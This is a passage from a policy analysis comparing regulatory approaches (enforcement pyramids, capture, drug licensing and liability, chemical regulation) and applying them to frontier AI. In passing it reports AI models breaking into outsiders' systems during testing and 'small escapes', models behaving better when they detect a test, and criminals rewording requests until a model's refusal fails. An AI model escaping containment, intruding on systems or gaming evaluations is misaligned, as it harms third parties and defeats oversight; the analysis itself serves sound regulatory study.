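The evidence in the book for this "benign big gun" theory is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian regulators identified a group with enormous powers that they almost never used, such as the central bank's power to take over other banks. But its data couldn't show whether those regulators achieved more than others. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War. He reckoned that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey if the government credibly threatened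 the 5%. *Building Better Compliance* cites this much-quoted estimate and warns that corporate enforcement still relies too heavily on aphorisms and hunches.

### Capture, and a third player

The conditions that help a regulator and a company trust each other also make capture easier, where the regulator starts to serve the company's interests. The Australian study found that regulators were less likely to prosecute when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and recruited many of them from that industry. Prosecuting less could reflect healthy cooperation or capture, and the figures alone can't show which.

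Some sympathy for a company can be helpful. In Scholz's example, a regulator who cares about the factory's costs may stop demanding the unnecessary equipment, which could leave both sides better off. But a regulator who cares too much will stay flexible even when the factory evades the rules, and tit for tat will then stop working.

Rotating inspectors would reduce capture, but it would also prevent trust from developing. Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose giving a public-interest group the right to see everything the regulator sees, to join the negotiations, and to sue or prosecute if the regulator won't. In a unionised factory, for example, an elected safety representative could accompany the inspector and take the company to court if the inspector let a serious breach pass. The company would then have to win over the representative as well as the regulator. Because it might win over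 both, rival groups should be able to compete for the role.

An early critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that the theory of responsive regulation underestimates how many subtle ways interest groups can influence government, and that neither pyramids nor public-interest groups are likely to make regulation serve the general welfare. Competition between groups can partly address this, but only if several groups have enough money and expertise to compete.

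### Regulators outside government

Neil Gunningham, Peter Grabosky and Darren Sinclair developed smart regulation in a 1998 book on environmental policy. Gunningham and Sinclair, in *Designing Smart Regulation*, condense its conclusions into five principles:

1. Combine tools, but use no more of them than the problem requires.
2. Prefer the least intrusive measures that work.
3. Escalate if they fail.
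4. Give power to whoever is best placed to use it, inside or outside government.
5. Look for measures that benefit the company as well as the public.

Their best example of the fourth principle concerns oil tankers. Governments had tried to fine ships that deliberately discharged oil at sea, with almost no effect, partly because nobody was there to see the discharges. A new regime required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Shipbuilders, insurers and the private societies that certify ships could enforce this rule more easily than governments could, because they had no reason to help an owner avoid it and an owner couldn't operate without them.

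Gunningham and Sinclair therefore give the pyramid three sides, one for government, one for industry self-regulation, and one for outsiders such as insurers, banks and pressure groups. One side may fill a gap in another. A bank can question a borrower closely before lending, but afterwards its only real threat may be to call in the loan. An insurer has a wider range of sanctions, but it may still need the government to make companies disclose information and to deal with those that ignore the insurer, just as the nuclear industry's peer inspectors needed the federal regulator.

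### Which combinations work

Some regulatory tools work well together in almost any setting. For example, an American programme encouraged companies to cut their toxic emissions further than the law required. The existing limits stayed in force, so companies that didn't volunteer couldn't use the programme as an excuse to do less.

Other tools interfere with each other. A carbon tax lets each company decide how much to cut its emissions and how, so the companies that can do so cheaply make most of the cuts. If the government also requires every company to meet the same energy efficiency standard, companies lose much of that choice, and the same reduction costs more. Gunningham and Sinclair would still accept the extra cost where pollution is concentrated in one place, such as a river, because a low national average doesn't help the people living beside it.

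Tools that conflict when used together may work one after the other. Australia let industry phase out a group of ozone-depleting chemicals voluntarily, but passed a law that would automatically impose tradeable quotas if companies missed their targets. The law set the trigger well short of the country's treaty limit, leaving what Gunningham and Sinclair call a buffer zone. Writing the consequence into law also left companies less to gain by lobbying. Gunningham and Sinclair say the results of some other combinations, such as an industry code with individual companies' promises, depend on the circumstances.

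Gunningham and Sinclair discuss rules, auditors and insurers directly. Their analysis can extend to liability by analogy with a pollution tax, since both put a price on harm and let the company decide how to respond.

| Tool | Place in the scheme | Can it become tougher for one company? |
|---|---|---|
| Advance rules | The government side, from disclosure to loss of a licence | Yes, if the law provides intermediate steps |
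| Audits | Mainly a trigger that shows when milder measures have failed | Partly; the auditor can look harder, but somebody else must impose a penalty |
| Liability | A price on harm | Only after harm, when a court may treat ignored warnings as evidence of carelessness |
| Insurance | The middle of the outsiders' side | Yes, through inspections, premiums and refusal to cover |

Under this scheme, compulsory disclosure works well with insurance because insurers need the information. Voluntary audits come before compulsory ones, which should already be in law in case companies stop cooperating. A rule that dictates a particular precaution works less well with liability, for the same reason that an efficiency standard works badly with a carbon tax. But as in Shavell's model, a minimum rule can still be worth having when many victims never sue.

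### What the critics found

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) draws on about fifty interviews at Britain's environment department, whose jobs included stopping fishing boats from exceeding their quotas. Boats moved around and could land their catch at many places, and inspectors could check only a very small proportion of them. Nobody could say how much cheating went undetected, so it was unclear whether tougher enforcement was needed.

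They identify several other difficulties with the pyramid:

- Climbing it one step at a time may be wrong when the danger is catastrophic.
- A regulator that has punished a company may find it hard to return to friendly persuasion.
- A company may hear different demands from several regulators, and be unsure which matters.
- Some companies respond much more to competitors than to any regulator.

They also report the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that the pyramid can be unfair. A company that does widespread harm may receive only advice if it cooperates, while one that commits a minor offence may face a heavy penalty if it argues.

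Braithwaite later accepted part of this criticism. He still wanted regulators to start by talking, but proposed that their next step should depend on the company. They would keep negotiating with a well-meaning company, penalise a calculating one, and revoke the licence of one too incompetent or irrational to respond to either approach. This avoids wasting time on companies that won't respond, but only if the regulator can tell the three types apart.

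Baldwin and Black propose that regulators respond not only to whether a company complies, but also to how it thinks and operates, what other institutions are doing, how different tools work, whether enforcement is succeeding, and how all of these are changing. The advice is sensible, but a regulator that couldn't afford enough boat inspections may not be able to afford to follow it. Baldwin and Black acknowledge this concern.

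They are also cautious about saving money by sending inspectors wherever the estimated risk is highest, because this approach tends to concentrate on familiar risks and miss new ones. That would be a particular weakness in Case C, where nobody has named the harm.

Tests of responsive regulation are fairly rare. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked businesses how an enforcement agency had reacted to them during investigations. They found little sign that the agency used tit for tat. Where it did, there was a slight effect on businesses' behaviour and none on their attitudes. A gentler version, based on restorative justice, improved attitudes but not behaviour. Because the agency hardly used tit for tat, the study is weak evidence against the strategy, but it does suggest that the strategy is difficult to carry out.

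*Enhanced Enforcement Outcomes Through a Responsive Regulation Approach to Sales Tax Enforcement* reports better results when officials worked closely with businesses that had evaded sales tax and held back harsher penalties while the businesses cooperated. The officials already knew who had cheated, which is often the hardest part of enforcement. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) suggests that success also depends on whether the regulator can align the law with what the regulated people consider right. If so, a strategy that works on tax evaders in one place may fail on fishermen in another.

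### Repeated dealings with a handful of companies

Tit for tat works only if the parties deal with each other repeatedly, breaches are visible and everyone can survive the mistakes. Frontier AI meets the first condition. There are only a few large developers, and each must normally send California a summary of its internal risks every three months, which is more regular contact than most factories have with a regulator.

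But repeated meetings aren't enough if the punishment is too small. SB 53's maximum fine is less than a day's revenue for any large developer, and skipping a month of safety tests could easily be worth more. A developer that believes its next model will decide the race may also care little about how a regulator treats it afterwards.

California's law can't threaten developers with the loss of a licence, because they don't need one. The White House task force's vague warning against delays in reporting may work for a while, but it gives companies little idea of what the government would do next. If the government had a power to shut down a whole developer, it might hesitate to use it when thousands of businesses relied on that developer's models, as it would with the television station. A more believable series of steps might start with advice and move to compulsory inspection, then limits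 on what one model may connect to, suspension of that model, and finally a ban on training new ones.

All the conditions that the Australian study linked to lenient enforcement are also likely to apply to AI regulation. The regulator would oversee few companies in one industry, its inspectors would see the same people often, and it would have to recruit many of its inspectors from those companies. This strengthens the case for Ayres and Braithwaite's third player. METR already plays part of this role at Anthropic, but it has no right to join negotiations with a regulator or to prosecute. Sharing everything with a public-interest group would be dangerous if the files explained how to get around a model's safeguards. The government could vet a few groups for access, but this would reduce competition between them.

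### Breaches that nobody sees

A regulator can't respond to cheating it doesn't know about. Suppose that in Scholz's example the regulator notices only one breach in four. Cheating for a year still saves the factory $1 million, but the expected punishment falls from $2 million to $500,000, so cheating pays even if the factory is certain to face the regulator again.

Breaches at AI companies are probably harder to see than smoke from a factory. In Case B, Anthropic's models broke into real systems without the company noticing at the time. The lesson of the oil tankers is to look for requirements that are easy to check. It is much easier to check whether a test environment has a working internet connection than whether a company designed the test carefully enough.

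Employees could also help inspectors. Ayres and Braithwaite report that staff in mines and nursing homes often privately told friendly inspectors about problems that head office wouldn't pay to fix, while confrontational inspectors learned little. Inspectors of AI companies would probably need such tips even more.

However, escalation mainly changes what a company is willing to do, and in Case B the developer's main problem was what it had failed to anticipate. Because Anthropic disclosed the break-ins itself, a regulator following the pyramid would have begun with advice. Yeung's objection applies here, because the victims might reasonably expect more than advice. There is still a good argument for leniency, since punishing a company that discloses would discourage future disclosures. But neither leniency nor punishment afterwards would have uncovered the fault sooner.

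### Starting higher

Gunningham and Sinclair say that gradual escalation is inappropriate when there is a serious risk of irreversible or catastrophic damage. A nuclear plant, for example, may explode while the regulator is still working out how firm to be. They suggest then applying several tools at once, including a legal safety net, instead of waiting for each to fail before adding the next.

For frontier AI, this needn't mean treating developers as criminals from the outset. Ayres and Braithwaite have a separate pyramid for whole industries, which ranks types of regulation by how closely the government intervenes. It runs from self-regulation, through rules that companies write and the government approves and enforces, to detailed government rules and finally automatic punishment. A regulator can start high on this pyramid and low on the one for sanctions. It could inspect every frontier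 model before release, for example, but respond to honest mistakes with advice.

SB 53 already resembles the second level, except that no official has to approve a company's safety framework. Adding approval would be a modest step up. Requiring a licence for each release, along with an outside audit and enough insurance, would be a larger one. These requirements would slow harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and officials would need to know what to look for. They might also produce the resentment that Braithwaite saw in nursing homes and make engineers less willing to volunteer information.

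Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, describe Hunter's study of British environmental records from 2010 to 2021. Companies that had never offended differed financially from those that had, and Hunter asks whether regulators should pay attention to some companies before their first offence. There are too few frontier AI developers for regulators to find such patterns, but the small number makes it possible to inspect them all.

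A less drastic alternative would keep the pyramid but escalate in response to warning signs instead of harm. Refusing an auditor access, missing a report or releasing a model before finishing its tests could each automatically trigger a tougher response. This approach applies the Australian buffer zone to AI. It would suit Case A, where a criminal uses a model for a familiar kind of cyberattack, because a regulator could act once a model became too helpful in standard hacking tests. It would also help with Case B if developers had to report small escapes.

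In Case C, the regulator doesn't know what to measure or how wide the buffer should be. It could still require a limited release first, as in the model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, and cap the number of users while the developer investigated any behaviour it couldn't explain. But even developers don't fully understand their models, so almost every release would give the regulator some reason to wait.

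## Medicines: licensing, monitoring, liability and compulsory cover in one system

Every new medicine goes on sale before anyone knows all its side effects. Governments have dealt with this by combining advance approval, monitoring, lawsuits and, in some countries, compulsory insurance. They built much of this system after a disaster that the tests of the time had failed to prevent.

### Thalidomide and the burden of proof

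In 1957 the West German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide as a sedative. Doctors in 46 countries gave it to pregnant women, often for morning sickness, although the company hadn't tested it in pregnancy. It caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 children, most visibly missing or shortened limbs. West Germany had no procedure for checking a drug's safety before sale, and even the medicines law it passed in 1961 required little more than registration.

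American law was somewhat stricter. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could reject an unsafe drug, but if it did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, found the evidence of its safety inadequate and kept asking for more. She noticed a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, whose patients had developed nerve damage, and she asked whether the drug was safe for a fetus. She still had no good answer in late 1961, when doctors connected thalidomide with birth defects. The American distributor had meanwhile given out samples for loosely organised trials, so the drug still injured some American children.

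Kelsey held the drug back because the company hadn't shown that it was safe. She hadn't predicted missing limbs, and a reviewer can demand proof of safety without naming the danger. Until 1962, as the US Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) recounts, the FDA had to prove harm to keep a drug off the market. Congress then strengthened Kelsey's approach by requiring the manufacturer to prove that its drug was safe and effective. The European Economic Community followed in 1965 with a directive that required approval before sale. In Case C, where nobody has named the harm, a burden of proof like this is more promising than a list of forbidden outcomes, though its value depends on the quality of the tests.

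### What a clinical trial can miss

Suppose a company gives a new drug to 3,000 people and none of them suffers liver failure. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The company can therefore be roughly 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. It can't rule out a risk of 1 in 2,000, which would mean 1,000 cases of liver failure if two million people took the drug.

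If a trial of n people finds no cases of a harm, the highest plausible risk p is about 3/n, the approximate solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 1,000 people is harmed, the true risk could still be about 1 in 333, and ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 people. According to MDedge, a medical news service, most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 people and follow them for six months or less.

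This calculation works for harms so rare that a single case would attract attention. Doctors could recognise thalidomide's effects partly because the limb defects it caused are very unusual. A drug's effect on heart attacks is harder to detect, because many of the patients who have one would have had it anyway. Suppose 10 in 1,000 patients have a heart attack each year without the drug and 15 in 1,000 with it. A one-year trial with 1,000 people on the drug and 1,000 on a placebo would produce about five extra heart attacks, and chance often produces a gap that large. With 10,000 people in each group, the gap would be about 50, which would very rarely happen by chance.

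A larger trial doesn't help if it enrols the wrong people or ends too soon. Testing thalidomide on 100,000 men would not have revealed its effects in pregnancy, and a six-month trial can't detect an injury that takes two years to appear.

### Problems found after approval

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, measured how often the FDA learns of new risks after approving a drug. They followed all 222 new drugs and biological products the agency approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new "boxed warnings" (the most prominent warnings on an American drug label) and FDA safety announcements.

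They found 123 such events, affecting 71 products, or 32% of those studied. Only three were withdrawals. Half of the affected products had their first event more than 4.2 years after approval. Some problems take much longer to find. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* lists a trial in breast cancer patients that revealed deaths and tumour growth 13 years after the anaemia drug epoetin was approved.

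These figures count FDA actions, so they depend on how closely the agency was monitoring drugs. Joseph Ross, one of the researchers, told MDedge that the announcements showed the FDA was doing a good job of following new drugs. A drug with no new warnings may be safe, or it may have had too little scrutiny.

Downing and colleagues also looked for warning signs at the time of approval. Events were 2.2 times as frequent among products with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on preliminary evidence of benefit, and 1.9 times as frequent among those it approved close to its deadline. But products it reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate. Officials may make worse decisions when they have to hurry to meet a deadline, while the products they reviewed fastest may have been the easiest to assess.

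More recent cancer drugs show a similar need for monitoring. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 such drugs (69%) approved from 2011 to 2020 had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This share isn't comparable with the earlier 32% because it includes less serious new warnings. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* reports that 14 of 37 targeted cancer drugs gained at least one new boxed warning after approval.

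### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its main selling point was that it caused fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients confirmed this, but those taking Vioxx had at least four times as many heart attacks as those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether naproxen had prevented heart attacks or Vioxx had caused them.

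The FDA and Merck didn't add these results to the label until April 2002. The FDA had no legal power to order a label change until Congress granted it in 2007. About 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx by September 2004, when Merck withdrew it after a trial testing whether it prevented bowel polyps showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo.

The trials used to approve Vioxx tested whether it relieved pain and spared the stomach, and weren't designed to measure a moderate increase in heart attacks. Doctors' reports weren't much help either, since a doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. The decisive evidence came from a controlled trial that Merck was running for another purpose.

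Most of the lawsuits came after the withdrawal, when the danger was already known, but they brought out internal documents, including a memo showing that the published report of the 2000 trial had left out three heart attacks. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion, about two years of Vioxx sales, to settle most of the claims. The prospect of paying had not made Merck stop selling the drug when the first warning appeared. Merck's insurance covered only about $630 million of these claims, so its insurers had much less to lose than Merck and less reason to investigate.

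### Should approval protect the company from lawsuits?

In April 2000, Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic in Vermont with a migraine. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, directly into her arm. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her hand and then her forearm. The label warned of gangrene if the drug entered an artery, but it had no specific warning about direct injection into a vein. Giving the drug through a drip would have almost eliminated the risk.

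A jury awarded Levine $7.4 million. Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved the label, so federal law displaced, or preempted, her state-law claim. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Levine. FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning before the agency approves the change, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger one. A lower court had found that neither Wyeth nor the FDA had given more than passing attention to the choice between injection and drip.

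The majority also gave a more general reason for allowing lawsuits. The FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and manufacturers knew more about their own products than the agency did, especially once people were using them. The majority wrote that lawsuits "uncover unknown drug hazards" and encourage companies to disclose risks promptly, and that the chance of compensation may lead injured people to come forward with information.

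But Levine's case is a poor example of an unknown hazard, because Wyeth had learned of a similar injury in 1967 and there was evidence of at least 20 amputations before hers. The company could have analysed these reports together and strengthened the warning. Her case is better evidence that lawsuits can make a company act on information it already has.

The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, argued in its brief that such lawsuits undermine the FDA's decisions and encourage warnings that aren't based on science. The concern is reasonable, since a doctor who has to read fifty remote risks may overlook the serious one. Justice Stephen Breyer, who voted for Levine, added that lawsuits might sometimes interfere with a label the FDA had carefully designed, or raise prices until some patients couldn't get the drugs they needed. He suggested that the FDA could issue regulations making some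 labelling requirements a maximum as well as a minimum. The FDA had claimed in 2006 that its approvals already worked this way, but the majority gave that claim no weight, partly because the FDA had reversed its view without consulting the states or giving a reasoned explanation.

Other patients have no such right to sue. In 1976, Congress expressly overrode state requirements for medical devices that differ from federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that this barred the claims of a patient whose balloon catheter had burst in his artery, because the catheter had passed the FDA's full approval process. Congress has never passed an equivalent clause for prescription drugs.

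In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that patients who developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic stomach drug could not sue its makers over the warning label. Makers of generics must copy the brand-name label, so they couldn't have strengthened the warning themselves. Two patients with the same injury from the same chemical can therefore have different rights, depending on which version the pharmacist gave them. Generics account for about nine in ten American prescriptions, and their makers have little financial reason to look for new dangers if they can't change the warning or be sued over it.

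### Germany's Medicines Act

Germany planned for unforeseeable injuries when it rewrote its medicines law. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung des Arzneimittelrechts* (1975), the government bill that became the Medicines Act of 1976, replaced registration with licensing. A company would have to prove that its drug was effective, safe and of adequate quality. Officials would check the company's documents but would not normally repeat its tests. The government said repeating them would be disproportionately expensive and would make the state fully responsible for the result.

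Parliament's health committee considered a working system for collecting and acting on reports of side effects as important as the licence itself. Its rapporteurs, Sayn-Wittgenstein-Hohenstein and Egert (1976), explained in *Bericht des Ausschusses für Jugend, Familie und Gesundheit* that this was because animal tests were only a limited guide to human reactions and trials often had too few patients to detect rare, serious side effects. For legal reasons, the committee didn't oblige doctors to report side effects, preferring to make reporting an ethical duty of their profession.

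The medical experts who testified agreed that even with both layers, a disaster like thalidomide could happen again. The committee concluded that victims should receive compensation even if neither the manufacturer nor the licensing authority was at fault. There were three proposals for how to pay:

- The government's bill would have created a compensation fund with compulsory contributions.
- The drug industry, after objecting that strict liability for one industry was unconstitutional, proposed a mutual insurer that all the companies would support.
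- Commercial insurers, reversing their earlier position, offered to cover each company for up to 200 million Deutschmarks.

Parliament chose individual liability with compulsory cover. A company must now pay if its drug, used as intended, kills someone or substantially damages their health through effects that are beyond what is tolerable by medical standards. Hair loss from chemotherapy would not normally qualify. The company can't avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the danger, as it often could under the EU's general product liability rules. It is also liable for harm caused by labelling that was inadequate, but this is judged by the medical knowledge of the time.

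Germany changed its law in 2002 because patients found it hard to prove that a drug had caused their injury. If a drug was capable of causing the injury in the patient's circumstances, a court now presumes that it did, unless something else could have caused it. Patients can also demand relevant information from the company and the authorities.

The company must have cover from an independent insurer or a guarantee from a bank, and inspectors can ask to see the documents. Its liability under the Act is limited to €600,000 per person and €120 million per drug, or equivalent annual payments. If 10,000 people had valid claims after another disaster like thalidomide, the €120 million limit would leave them an average of €12,000 each, unless they could recover more under another law, for example by proving negligence. The limit therefore fails victims in the kind of disaster that inspired the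 Act. But insurers had offered to cover unforeseeable injuries only up to a fixed sum, so Parliament might not have been able to make cover compulsory without a limit.

### The American vaccine fund

In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led several American manufacturers to stop making it, and officials feared shortages. In 1986 Congress created a compensation programme financed by a tax on vaccines, set at 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. People who believe a covered vaccine injured them must generally apply to the programme before they can sue. The programme doesn't require them to prove that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless.

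The programme uses a table of injuries. If a listed injury appears within the listed time after vaccination, the claimant doesn't have to prove causation. Someone with an unlisted injury can still claim, but must show that the vaccine caused it. The programme can therefore pay for an injury that nobody foresaw, but claims for it are harder to prove until the injury has been identified and added to the table. By 2025 the programme had paid out more than $5 billion.

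| System | Who pays | What the injured person must show | Does the harm have to be foreseeable? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American lawsuit over a brand-name drug | The manufacturer | A defect, such as an inadequate warning, and causation | Usually | No general federal limit |
| German Medicines Act | The manufacturer, with compulsory cover | Intolerable harm from a drug capable of causing it | No | €120 million per drug |
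| American vaccine programme | A fund financed by a tax on doses | A listed injury, or causation | No | $250,000 for a death, and the same for pain and suffering |

The tax gives manufacturers little reason to make vaccines safer. Like Michigan's old fund for leaking fuel tanks, it charges the same for a safer product as for a more dangerous rival. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2011 that people can't sue manufacturers over a vaccine's design. Safety therefore depends heavily on licensing and monitoring.

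The same 1986 Act required doctors to report certain reactions, and the national reporting system that followed soon proved useful. In trials of RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, a few infants developed a dangerous bowel blockage, but too few for researchers to rule out chance. Within a year of the vaccine's approval in 1998, the system had received 15 reports of the same problem. Health officials advised doctors to stop using the vaccine, and its manufacturer withdrew it. Because of these reports, the makers of two replacement vaccines tested for the blockage in trials of more than 60,000 infants each before the vaccines reached the American market.

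### What carries over to frontier AI

An AI regulator could assume, as Germany does for medicines, that approval will miss some dangers and that monitoring matters just as much. Developers are in some ways better placed to monitor than drug companies, which depend heavily on doctors to notice and report side effects. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can search its records, as Anthropic did after Case B, and can withdraw the model from every user at once. It loses both advantages if it publishes the model for others to run.

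The reasoning in *Wyeth* would also suit developers that write their own safety frameworks. Unlike generic drug companies, they can strengthen their precautions whenever they learn something new, so official acceptance of an earlier framework would be a weak reason to protect them from lawsuits.

Germany's liability rule for medicines is more useful in Case C than most current AI rules, because it defines the harm by its result and doesn't excuse the company if that harm was unforeseeable. But it covers only death and damage to health, so it wouldn't help a business whose data an AI agent had copied. Causation would also be harder to prove than it is for medicines, because someone harmed by an AI system may not know that one was involved, whereas a patient usually knows which drug they took.

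Clinical trials are harder to copy for AI. Researchers choose the patients, decide which outcomes to measure, and compare people who took the drug with similar people who didn't. An AI model may injure people who never used it, and if it changes public debate across a whole country, there is no unaffected group for comparison. The rule of three also assumes that later users resemble those in the trial. In Case A, a developer might test 3,000 hacking requests and find that its model refuses them all, but that doesn't put the risk below 1 in 1,000, because a criminal will keep rewording the request until one gets through. The figure is even less reliable if the model's behaviour improves when it detects a test.

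A drug's active ingredient also stays the same for as long as it is on sale. AI developers update their models, connect them to new tools and often replace them within a year, so a danger that took 4.2 years to appear might emerge only after the model that caused it was replaced. A legislature that decided to license AI models would have to specify which changes required a new application.

Finally, AI models can act on their own, unlike drugs. The German committee thought that clinical trials were safer than a drug's first period on the market because researchers constantly checked the patients. In Case B, the models broke into outsiders' systems during testing, so a licence required only before release would have come too late to prevent the break-ins.

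## Chemicals: harms discovered decades late

A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, but for most of the twentieth century an American company could sell an industrial chemical without testing it. Some of the resulting illnesses took decades to appear. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, typically develops 20 to 50 years after exposure. By then the victim may have had several employers, the managers who chose the material may have retired, and the manufacturer may be bankrupt.

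### Who has to prove what

In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which put the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in charge of industrial chemicals. About 62,000 were already on the market, and companies could keep selling them without providing any safety data. The EPA could order tests, but it first had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to a lot of it. Showing the risk was hard without test data. The EPA eventually required tests for about 200 of these chemicals.

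To restrict a chemical, the EPA also had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would deal with the risk. In 1989, after ten years of preparation, it banned most asbestos products. Two years later a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down the ban. The judges didn't doubt that asbestos was dangerous, but found that the EPA hadn't properly considered milder measures. They also objected to the cost of some parts of the ban, such as $43 million to $76 million for each life saved by banning asbestos pipe. *TSCA Chemical Safety* (Bergeson and Engler, 2026) lists the "least burdensome" test, as the court interpreted it, among the law's most debilitating limitations.

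GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, 2009 testimony from Congress's audit office, counted five existing chemicals that the EPA had regulated since 1976. One was asbestos, although a court had overturned the EPA's ban on it. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* (2026) counts only one final, enforceable rule in the first 40 years of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), covering a group of industrial chemicals called PCBs.

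In 2016 Congress dropped the "least burdensome" requirement, told the EPA to judge risks without considering cost, and let it order testing without first showing a risk. But the EPA still has to prove that an existing chemical is dangerous, usually one substance at a time. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency had missed most of its deadlines. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene, Intends to Regulate 11 COUs*, the EPA had finished evaluating little more than a dozen chemicals by the end of 2025, when it issued six more evaluations in one day to meet a court-ordered deadline. About 42,000 chemicals are in active use in the United States, though many don't need a full evaluation.

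Even after the EPA finishes evaluating a chemical, a court can overturn the result. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the EPA's risk finding and rule for methylene chloride, a paint-stripping solvent whose fumes have killed dozens of people. Bergeson & Campbell's *The East Fork Decision* (2026) explains that decisions under TSCA need "substantial evidence", a more rigorous standard than federal agencies usually face. The EPA can also fail this standard by regulating too little. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* reports that another court sent back a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some routes of exposure unregulated.

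The European Union took a different approach in 2007 with the REACH regulation, whose principle is "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, and larger quantities require more tests. This applies to old substances as well as new ones.

| | Original TSCA (1976) | Reformed TSCA (2016) | REACH (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
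| What a company must provide to keep selling an old chemical | Nothing, unless the EPA can justify ordering tests | Nothing, unless the EPA orders tests, which is now easier | Safety data, above one tonne a year |
| Who must justify a restriction | The EPA, which must also choose the least burdensome one | The EPA | The authorities, though companies need permission to use some of the most dangerous substances |
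| Progress | About 200 tested and five regulated in three decades | About 20 evaluated by the end of 2025 | About 21,500 registered by the last deadline, in 2018 |

Registering a substance takes much less work than evaluating it, so these numbers aren't directly comparable. The European Chemicals Agency originally had to check only 5% of companies' files, and it often found important data missing. The European Commission's 2018 review concluded that REACH was working overall but that incomplete files were a serious problem, and the EU later raised the minimum share to 20%. Despite REACH's "no data, no market" rule, a company facing few checks can submit incomplete data without being questioned.

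### Asbestos

Life insurers were among the first to act on the dangers of asbestos. In 1918 a statistician at the American insurer Prudential reported that life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 a British government study found lung scarring in about a quarter of the workers it examined. Manufacturers also knew of the problem. In 1935 the president of the American company Raybestos-Manhattan wrote to a rival's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are".

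Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation for 33 years, sued several manufacturers after falling ill. He died before the trial, where the jury put the damages at about $79,000. The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in his favour in 1973. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) credits that decision with opening the modern era of asbestos litigation. The court held that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know and must test its products, so a company couldn't call a danger unforeseeable merely because it had avoided looking for it.

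Much larger sums followed. RAND, an American research institute, estimated that about 730,000 people had made claims by the end of 2002 and that companies and insurers had spent $70 billion on those claims. Claimants received about 42% of the money, and most of the rest went on lawyers' fees and other costs.

Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, which froze about 16,500 lawsuits. A trust for its victims opened in 1988, ran short of cash within two years and later cut its payments. It now pays about $5,000 on a claim it values at $100,000. More than 100 other companies have gone bankrupt over asbestos. Victims can often claim from several trusts, but those whose illness took longer to appear have generally received a smaller share of what they were owed.

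In 2024, the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still used in American industry. Chemical industry associations challenged parts of the ban as too strict, while a union and public health groups challenged it as too weak. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) dismissed all the challenges on November 19, 2026, because none of the challengers had shown standing, a personal stake that entitles someone to sue. According to Gelman, this is the first asbestos ban under the Toxic Substances Control Act to survive such a challenge. The court did not consider whether the EPA had enough evidence, and the ban doesn't cover asbestos already in older buildings.

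### PFAS

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that repel water and grease and barely break down in nature. In 1951 DuPont began using one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon in West Virginia. Its researchers found in 1961 that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981, after its supplier, 3M, reported birth defects in rats, DuPont checked seven babies born to exposed employees and found eye defects in two. By 1984 DuPont knew that PFOA had reached local drinking water.

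TSCA required companies to tell the EPA about evidence of a substantial risk, but the EPA learned of much of DuPont's evidence only in 2001, from Robert Bilott. Bilott was a lawyer who had obtained the company's papers while suing it on behalf of a farmer whose cattle were dying. In 2005, DuPont paid $16.5 million to settle the EPA's claims that it had withheld information. It took a private lawsuit to reveal that the company had broken its duty to report. The incident reporting that California now requires of AI developers could fail in the same way.

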